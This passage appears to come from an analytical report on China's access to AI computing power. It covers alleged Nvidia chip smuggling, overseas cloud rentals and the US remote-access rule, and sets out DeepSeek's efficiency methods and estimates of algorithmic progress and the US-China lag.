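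On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department added a Chinese electronics executive to the case. Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also say some of the Chinese customers had military ties. One of the other two defendants is awaiting trial, so no court has yet tested the main allegations.

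Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, which was already under suspicion, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown publicly where they all went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. Epoch treated them as separate, but the new charges connect Megaspeed to the Super Micro scheme, so the list may count some chips twice. If either case turns out to be much smaller than alleged, the estimate for the whole trade will fall.

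Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. In a Texas case, Hao Global admitted its part in a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. According to Epoch, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. A Florida case concerned 400 older A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s, that allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total. That is about $270,000 per shipment, or about nine chips at $30,000 each.

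### How useful are smuggled chips?

Nvidia argues that building data centres from smuggled chips makes no technical or economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised products. Buyers of smuggled chips have to arrange their own repairs and spare parts. Small batches of different chip models are also hard to combine into a large training cluster.

Small orders seriously limit what many buyers can do. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. With 2,000 H100s, the 35-day training run described above would take almost six months. A buyer could still use that many chips for experiments or to serve customers.

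The final buyers in the largest alleged schemes are unknown. If one Chinese developer had received Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, it could have trained a frontier model on them. But the Super Micro servers allegedly passed through a network of brokers, who may have divided them among many customers. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the 660,000 H100-equivalents ended up in clusters large enough for frontier training.

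Prices show that buyers value the chips despite these drawbacks. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so most of the risk falls on the people who get them into the country. The price rise also suggests that total supply, legal and illegal, fell further behind demand during 2026.

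### Location checks, inspectors and the objections

CNAS recommended that chips be able to prove they are not in China. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

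If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur shows that the chip is not in China. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network also causes delays.

Such a location check would not physically stop a chip from leaving Malaysia, but the chip's owner would soon have to explain why they could no longer prove where it was. It would also replace some of the guesswork in the smuggling estimates with a count of missing chips. Human inspectors may be less reliable. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants deceived American inspectors after the real servers had left for China.

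The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop legally exported chips from being redirected to China, was still before Congress in late November. Lawmakers renewed their calls for the bill when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, eleven days after he resigned on 12 November, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts said that Nvidia still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips".

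Nvidia has objected that built-in tracking or remote shutdown controls would give hackers a new way to attack its products and make foreign customers distrust American technology. The objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against a location check, which can work without letting anyone control the chip. In late 2025 Nvidia itself developed optional software that can help customers verify where their chips are. Beijing's summons over the H20 shows that the concern about trust is real, but Beijing was also looking for reasons to favour Chinese chips. In South-East Asia, customers who dislike the checks have few alternatives as long as Huawei can't meet demand even in China.

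Hiring more enforcement staff would be less contentious. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote, and the White House had asked for $313 million. The bureau spent about $55 million a year enforcing export controls, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. CNAS also proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, to give people inside a smuggling network a reason to expose it.

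The November 2026 rule requires licences for chip exports to countries with a high risk of diversion. This lets officials examine buyers before the chips leave, but it also delays honest customers. Neither these licences nor location checks can show who is remotely using a chip that stays in its approved location.

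## How much computing power do Chinese companies use abroad?

Chinese companies probably get about a third of their AI computing power by remotely using chips in other countries. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, even with chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence. A new American rule now threatens most of these arrangements.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border or change hands. When a company in Beijing rents a server in Malaysia, it sends data and receives results, but the chip stays in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley.

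Some rentals were still illegal. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经, explains that a company could break American law by renting while on the Entity List, by hiding behind a shell company or by moving the chips to China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive restricted chips, but it could rent someone else's. The bureau's May 2026 guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out.

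The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing would have given Washington some control over rentals. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but the Trump administration dropped it that week. At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a cloud company might need a licence to let Chinese customers train a model if it knew the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, though ordinary commercial training stayed legal.

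Congress has been working on a broader fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export control law to treat remote access like a physical export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

### The documented deals

The simplest way for Chinese companies to use chips abroad is to rent them from an American cloud company. Tencent agreed to pay Oracle about $7 billion to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in several South-East Asian data centres for five years, according to Financial Times figures cited in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026). SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer.

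Smaller cloud companies also buy chips and lease them to Chinese firms. ByteDance and Aolani Cloud planned to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, with hardware worth over $2.5 billion. ByteDance also rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British company, through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Nscale has about $3 billion of such deals with Chinese customers, including one that gives Tencent 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, summarising another Financial Times report).

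Chinese companies also build data centres abroad or have them built. Alibaba Cloud opened two in June 2026 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, bringing its total in Malaysia to five. ByteDance is the main tenant of a Johor site planned for 110 megawatts. The site's first phase opened in October 2022, the month the export controls began. A developer is building another site for ByteDance in Brazil, due to start operating in 2027. It is hard to estimate how many accelerators these projects will hold, because a cloud data centre also runs ordinary websites and databases. Owning a data centre abroad also does not give a Chinese subsidiary the right to import restricted chips.

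| Customer | Supplier and place | Chips | Reported | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s (planned) | March 2026 | 90,000 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | September 2026 | Over 5,000 |
| Tencent | Oracle, South-East Asia | About 100,000, type not given | By October 2026 | 100,000 to 250,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | December 2026 | 15,000 |

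The Oracle deal accounts for most of the uncertainty in the table. Tencent would pay about $70,000 per chip over five years, while the hardware in Aolani's project costs about $69,000 per B200. If Oracle were supplying B200s at that cost, the lease would barely cover the hardware, leaving almost nothing for buildings and electricity. Many of the chips are therefore probably cheaper models, so the lower end of the range is more likely.

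### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 in Thailand?

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused the company of breaking export controls. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In the same post, he accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

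Later accounts stated the claim with more certainty. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview published nine days later, the researcher Chris McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Kratsios had written "likely", and the sentence about Thailand referred to Moonshot's models in general.

Supplying Moonshot with its own GB300 servers without a licence would have been illegal. But using someone else's in Thailand over a network was not necessarily illegal in July 2026, unless Moonshot had concealed its identity or the chips had reached Thailand unlawfully.

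The statement, as quoted, does not include the number of chips or the name of any data centre or Thai company, so outsiders have little to check and no Thai operator had a specific accusation to answer. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China opposed politicising technology and trade. The reply, as quoted by 财经, did not mention the chips.

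The allegation is technically plausible. Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 GB300s could in theory pretrain K3 in five days implies that 5,000 could do it in 50, and Tencent's Indonesian lease is larger than that. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers would hold 256 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to do the same pretraining. If the documents are genuine, they show that Moonshot was willing to use banned chips, but they provide little evidence of where it trained K3.

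Although the accusation had not been proved, by early August the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, links this review to K3. Officials were already drafting a rule on remote access that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

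### What share lies abroad?

ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies' computing power in early 2026 at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million (36 per cent) rented abroad. The documented deals total 210,000 to 360,000, and several of them are newer than the estimate, so most of the 1 million is inferred.

ChinaTalk suggested that its estimate of how much computing power China's AI industry needs could help show how much the industry rents abroad, by subtracting what it has at home. If the industry needs 2.8 million H100-equivalents and has 1.8 million at home, it must get the other million, or 36 per cent, elsewhere. Small errors in the estimate of need change the result considerably. If the true need were half a million lower, the rented share would fall to 22 per cent, and if it were half a million higher, the share would rise to 45 per cent. An error in the domestic total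 would have a similar effect.

Other figures show that a million H100-equivalents is possible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, so Chinese customers would need to rent 11 per cent of them. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, a million would draw about 1.1 gigawatts. Johor alone had over 2.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under contract by 2026, up from less than 0.4 at the end of 2023, according to figures in 财经, though much of that capacity serves other customers or has not been built yet.

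A New York Times analysis found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). This count shows how widespread the practice is, but it can't be used to calculate the number of chips involved.

This evidence is consistent with Chinese companies getting between a fifth and a half of their computing power abroad. The share of frontier training done abroad may well be higher. People in the data centre business told 财经 that many Chinese developers had chosen to train their models abroad, where they could use large clusters of Nvidia's newest chips, and to serve users from data centres at home. Even so, all the chips Chinese companies rented abroad probably provided less computing power than OpenAI alone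 was using.

### What the November 2026 rule changes

The November rule's licence requirement for data centres still applies to the chips, and only when whoever delivers them or changes their use knows that they will serve a large Chinese customer. The rule does not declare computing itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it.

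The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about 333 B200s. ByteDance's Norwegian rental is at least six times that size. As Morrison Foerster explains, operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked sites, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on a large Chinese customer long after buying the chips.

Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, so some deals may survive. The threat is strongest against operators that want to buy more chips. An operator that already has enough might be tempted to keep its Chinese tenant without a licence, but this is also risky because the rule contains claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

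Several routes remain open:

- Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*. Washington could easily find and shut such sites, so they would be a poor foundation for a long project.
- A company can rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That works for serving users but not for a large training run.
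- The exemption for recommender systems could suit ByteDance, whose main products depend on them. The same chips can train language models, so an operator would have to watch what its customer was running.

### Can cloud companies tell who their customers are?

The rule depends on data centre operators knowing who is behind each account. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that operators must now identify their end users and check for indirect Chinese ownership. But a customer's name may not reveal who owns it. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filing for its American share sale did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed only "Spring" as a significant customer.

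Washington had been slow to require such checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Under the January 2026 policy on H200s, published in the Federal Register, buyers must screen remote users and licence applicants must list those with Chinese parent companies, but the policy covers only chips sold under those licences. ChinaTalk argues that without a general scheme the government cannot know how much compute Chinese companies use. Identity checks would make the estimates above much better, but they would be less effective against deliberate evaders, who can rent through a shell company with a local director.

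### How secure is the route, and who pays if it closes?

Rented compute is easier to cut off than chips already in China, because American pressure can reach both the supplier and the machine. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At Tencent's price, that sum would have rented about 10,000 chips for a year. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips while banks paused related loans.

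Host governments have a lot of investment to protect but little bargaining power, because their data centres need American chips. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Moonshot reportedly asked about data centre capacity in Europe, mainly for serving users (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). But Europe may be no safer for Chinese developers, because the rule applies to data centres anywhere.

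Washington could reopen the route just as quickly by reversing the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This seems to depart from past practice, since a specialist quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen such a rule written outside the bureau. A policy made that close to the president could become a bargaining chip in trade talks with Beijing.

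SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The losses will fall unevenly. Oracle's lease to Tencent is worth about $1.4 billion a year, while Nscale relied on ByteDance for most of its 2025 revenue. Nvidia is better protected because other customers want its chips. It had also reportedly begun limiting its exposure before the rule by telling cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their customers non-Chinese (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). American investors also have nearly $7.5 billion in China-linked companies that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

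China would lose an estimated one million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train models at home and serve users from abroad, the reverse of their old arrangement. Foreign sites below the threshold could serve users, but the largest training runs would then depend on Huawei's chips and any Nvidia chips already in China.

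## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Chinese developers have found ways to train and run good models with much less computing power. They publish most of these methods, so American companies, which have more chips, can use them too. These gains in efficiency help explain why China has stayed close, but they could put China ahead only if a Chinese developer found a very valuable method and its rivals took a long time to copy it.

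### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that every token passes through. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and picks the best eight.

If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering the correction when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when the expert gets too few.

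A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token. The real saving is smaller, because that model would also be more capable. Based on earlier studies, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a model of equal quality takes about half as much compute.

Mixture of experts does not save memory, since all the parameters have to be ready for use. At 8 bits each, V3's parameters fill 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight H800s can hold.

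### Compressed and sparse attention

A model uses the earlier text to generate each new token. In standard attention, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer. It uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is, and the value holds the information it takes from the token. The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, grow with the text and can fill much of a chip's memory.

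V3 stores a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the keys and values. The list has 576 numbers per token in each layer, while standard attention in a model of the same shape would need 32,768. This 57-fold saving overstates V3's advantage a little, because few developers still use standard attention. A common alternative shares keys and values between parts of the model and stores 2,048 numbers, about 3.6 times as many as V3.

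Even with shorter lists, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the arithmetic if the model compares every token with every earlier one. DeepSeek's V3.2 therefore added sparse attention. A scoring step that takes little computation picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model does the full calculation only on those.

V4 goes further by alternating between two kinds of layer. One kind merges each short run of tokens into a single entry, scores the entries and reads only those with the highest scores. The other merges much longer runs and reads every entry. Both also keep the most recent tokens in full. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro does 27 per cent as much arithmetic as V3.2 for each new token and needs a cache 10 per cent the size, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The savings on a short question are much smaller.

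Moonshot has developed a hybrid architecture that uses linear attention in some layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation needed for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

These methods suit Chinese developers especially well because HBM is the scarcest part of Huawei's accelerators. They help most with the long texts that models produce in agentic work and reinforcement learning.

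### Low-precision arithmetic

Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory the numbers take up. But an 8-bit format has only 256 possible values, so if its range has to include one very large number, it may round many small ones to zero.

DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic by dividing the numbers into small groups, each with its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. It also moved running totals into 32-bit arithmetic at short intervals and kept a few sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in 16-bit versions.

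Other developers have gone down to 4 bits. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alibaba has techniques that can halve the memory its Qwen models need, and Moonshot trained a reasoning model to run in a 4-bit format from the start. DeepSeek's V4 also stores its experts in 4 bits, which saves memory but does not yet speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do these calculations a third more efficiently. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, noted that some studies have found that extremely low precision makes models worse.

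### Reinforcement learning without a second network

In reinforcement learning, the developer needs a standard for judging the model's attempts. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method, trains a second network to predict how well each attempt will score. This network is often about as large as the model itself. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored higher than predicted.

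DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it used for V3, R1 and V4, drops the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average score becomes the standard:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

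GRPO roughly halves the memory and arithmetic needed for the training step if the second network it removes would have been as large as the model. The total saving is smaller because generating the attempts usually takes most of the computing power.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, that took

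6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The pretraining took 2,048 H800s less than two months, or 2.664 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and all later training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million, and at an assumed rent of $2 an hour,

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

The figures are consistent with each other. They imply that each chip did about 343 trillion useful operations a second during pretraining. That is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, close to the usual 40 per cent. But DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit precision, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Sending data between the model's experts over the H800's slow links probably cancelled much of the speed gained from the lower precision.

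The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one successful training run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $61 million for 2,048 H800s at $30,000 each. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU hours counted for post-training are too few to include much of that model's training. If the final run uses a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, as Cunningham estimates, the computing to develop V3 cost at least $28 million.

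DeepSeek has used its later savings mainly to build larger models. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times as much as V3. The smaller V4 Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that it beat V3.2 on most benchmarks even before any further training.

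### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is poorly understood. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* found published estimates for pretraining ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

The lowest estimates come from experiments on small models. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes tests in which researchers combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held the data and model size fixed. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time and extrapolated the results to large models.

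Higher estimates come from comparing released models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study of this kind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Improvement per year |
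|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small-scale pretraining, data and design together, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | About 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated from small models | About 2.1-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute needed for equal performance | 2- to 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning; a best guess | 10-fold (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) |
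| MIRI | Compute needed to reach a level that another model has already reached | About 60-fold |

Epoch's guess is higher than the experimental results partly because it includes reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Running finished models has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a threefold improvement to better algorithms.

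MIRI's figure is the most relevant to how quickly a follower can catch up. It counts everything followers learn from leaders, including through distillation, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can push the frontier forward. It also depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. The compute needed to reach a given level falls tenfold in about seven months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year, and in just over two years if it improves threefold a year.

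At either rate, chip controls can delay when a Chinese developer reaches a given level of capability, but they can't prevent it indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly warns that limits on computing power in general would probably become unworkable if algorithms kept improving.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with the size of the training run. In their data, according to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data together accounted for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.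 The savings from both changes grow with scale.

If new methods help more at larger scale, a company with more compute will gain more from them, even if every company learns of them at the same time. It will also find such methods more easily, because a method that works well only at large scale may show little benefit in a small test.

The evidence that algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale is thin. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested showed no sign of helping more at larger scale. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that they did not test most of the recent Chinese methods. Some gains may shrink with scale. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, careful data selection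 may matter less for large models because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

### How a tenfold gap becomes a lag of months

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can still be less than a year behind, because effective compute grows so fast. If both sides use the same algorithms and grow at the same rate, then

lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

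*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year and that pretraining efficiency has improved about threefold a year. Using these figures for illustration, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, so a tenfold gap in effective compute amounts to a lag of 12 × log 10 ÷ log 13.5, or 10.6 months.

The table shows how the lag changes with the rate of algorithmic progress. The last column uses Parrack's assumption that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

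| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Lag for a 10-fold gap | Lag for a 3.5-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 7.2-fold | 14.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 10.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 4.5-fold | 10-fold | 45-fold | 7.3 months | 3.9 months |

With faster progress, the developer with fewer chips trails by fewer months, but it still has the same fraction of its rival's effective compute. Under these assumptions, the lag can stay below a year indefinitely without reaching zero.

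The lag is also poor evidence of how efficient Chinese developers are, because the efficiency it implies depends on how fast effective compute grows. Their average lag from 2023 to 2025 was seven months. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, that lag corresponds to a 4.6-fold disadvantage in effective compute, so a Chinese developer with a tenth of its rival's compute must have been about twice as efficient. If it grows 45-fold a year, the disadvantage is ninefold, and the same developer needed to be barely more efficient than its rival.

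The weakest assumption is that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. If the American company's larger research budget made its algorithms improve faster, the lag would grow every year unless the Chinese developer could learn what its rival had found.

### Does efficiency help the poorer side more?

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that efficiency gains can offset a gap in compute only if the side with less compute benefits more. Of the ways to gain efficiency, Epoch thinks only inventing better methods could take that side past the frontier, since copying methods or distilling models mainly helps it catch up.

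A shortage of chips may encourage invention. To cope with the H800's slow links to other chips, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data while the rest calculated. For V4, it wrote a program that overlaps data movement and calculation more closely and runs models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Chan says efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese companies than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". Epoch adds that a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

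But American companies also have good reasons to save compute. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, so a method that saved 10 per cent would be worth $5 billion, or nearly 900 times the quoted cost of training DeepSeek's V3. American developers publish much less about their methods than Chinese developers do, which may make the Chinese developers look more inventive than they are.

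In a rare disclosure, OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The cause could be better algorithms, more compute or both. On the forum LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the rapid improvement may not last. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief scientist notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Still, the data give no sign that American companies have neglected efficiency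 because they have plenty of chips.

Testing new methods also takes compute, which favours the side with more chips. DeepSeek successfully tested 8-bit training on a model about the size of its earlier V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, over roughly a trillion tokens. Training an 8-bit and a 16-bit version for that test would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 per cent of the compute for V3's main training run.

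Published methods spread quickly. Zhipu has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to Chan. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. An American researcher introduced Muon in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it for large models. American companies can use Chinese methods just as easily, because they have detailed reports and working code to draw on.

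Methods that a company keeps secret also spread, only more slowly. Within seven months, a small academic team with little public information came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Chinese developers benefit because American companies keep more secrets than they do. But Epoch points out that even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while its rival made further progress.

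Epoch concludes that more efficient algorithms probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The argument is convincing for steady improvements to known methods, which both sides can make and copy. It is weaker for rare, major discoveries, and Epoch does not rule out a breakthrough that changes the outcome.

### A new paradigm found first in China

The best case for China is that one discovery can make up for the whole compute gap. For example, Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that switching from conventional models to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1, helped about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run.

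Such a discovery may not require many chips. The Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. The Transformer beat the LSTM by a noticeable margin even in Gundlach and colleagues' very small experiments. A Chinese company that could not win by scaling up known methods would also have more reason to look for new ones.

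If a developer had a tenth of its rival's compute, a discovery that raised its effective compute tenfold would only let it catch up. One of China's richer companies, whose rival has 3.5 times as much compute, would end up with almost three times the rival's effective compute. By the formula for the lag, that is a lead of roughly five months if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Once the rival learned the method, it would again have 3.5 times the Chinese company's effective compute.

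To keep a lasting lead, the company would therefore have to keep the method secret for a year or more, or make further discoveries before its rivals caught up. Secrecy would be a change for companies such as DeepSeek, which publish their methods and let anyone download their models. It also might not work for long. OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek matched o1-preview in four months. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

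## How far can copying American models take Chinese developers?

Chinese companies have probably made large-scale use of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation may have cut the compute they need severalfold, but it is much better for catching up than for taking the lead.

### Why answers are cheaper than discoveries

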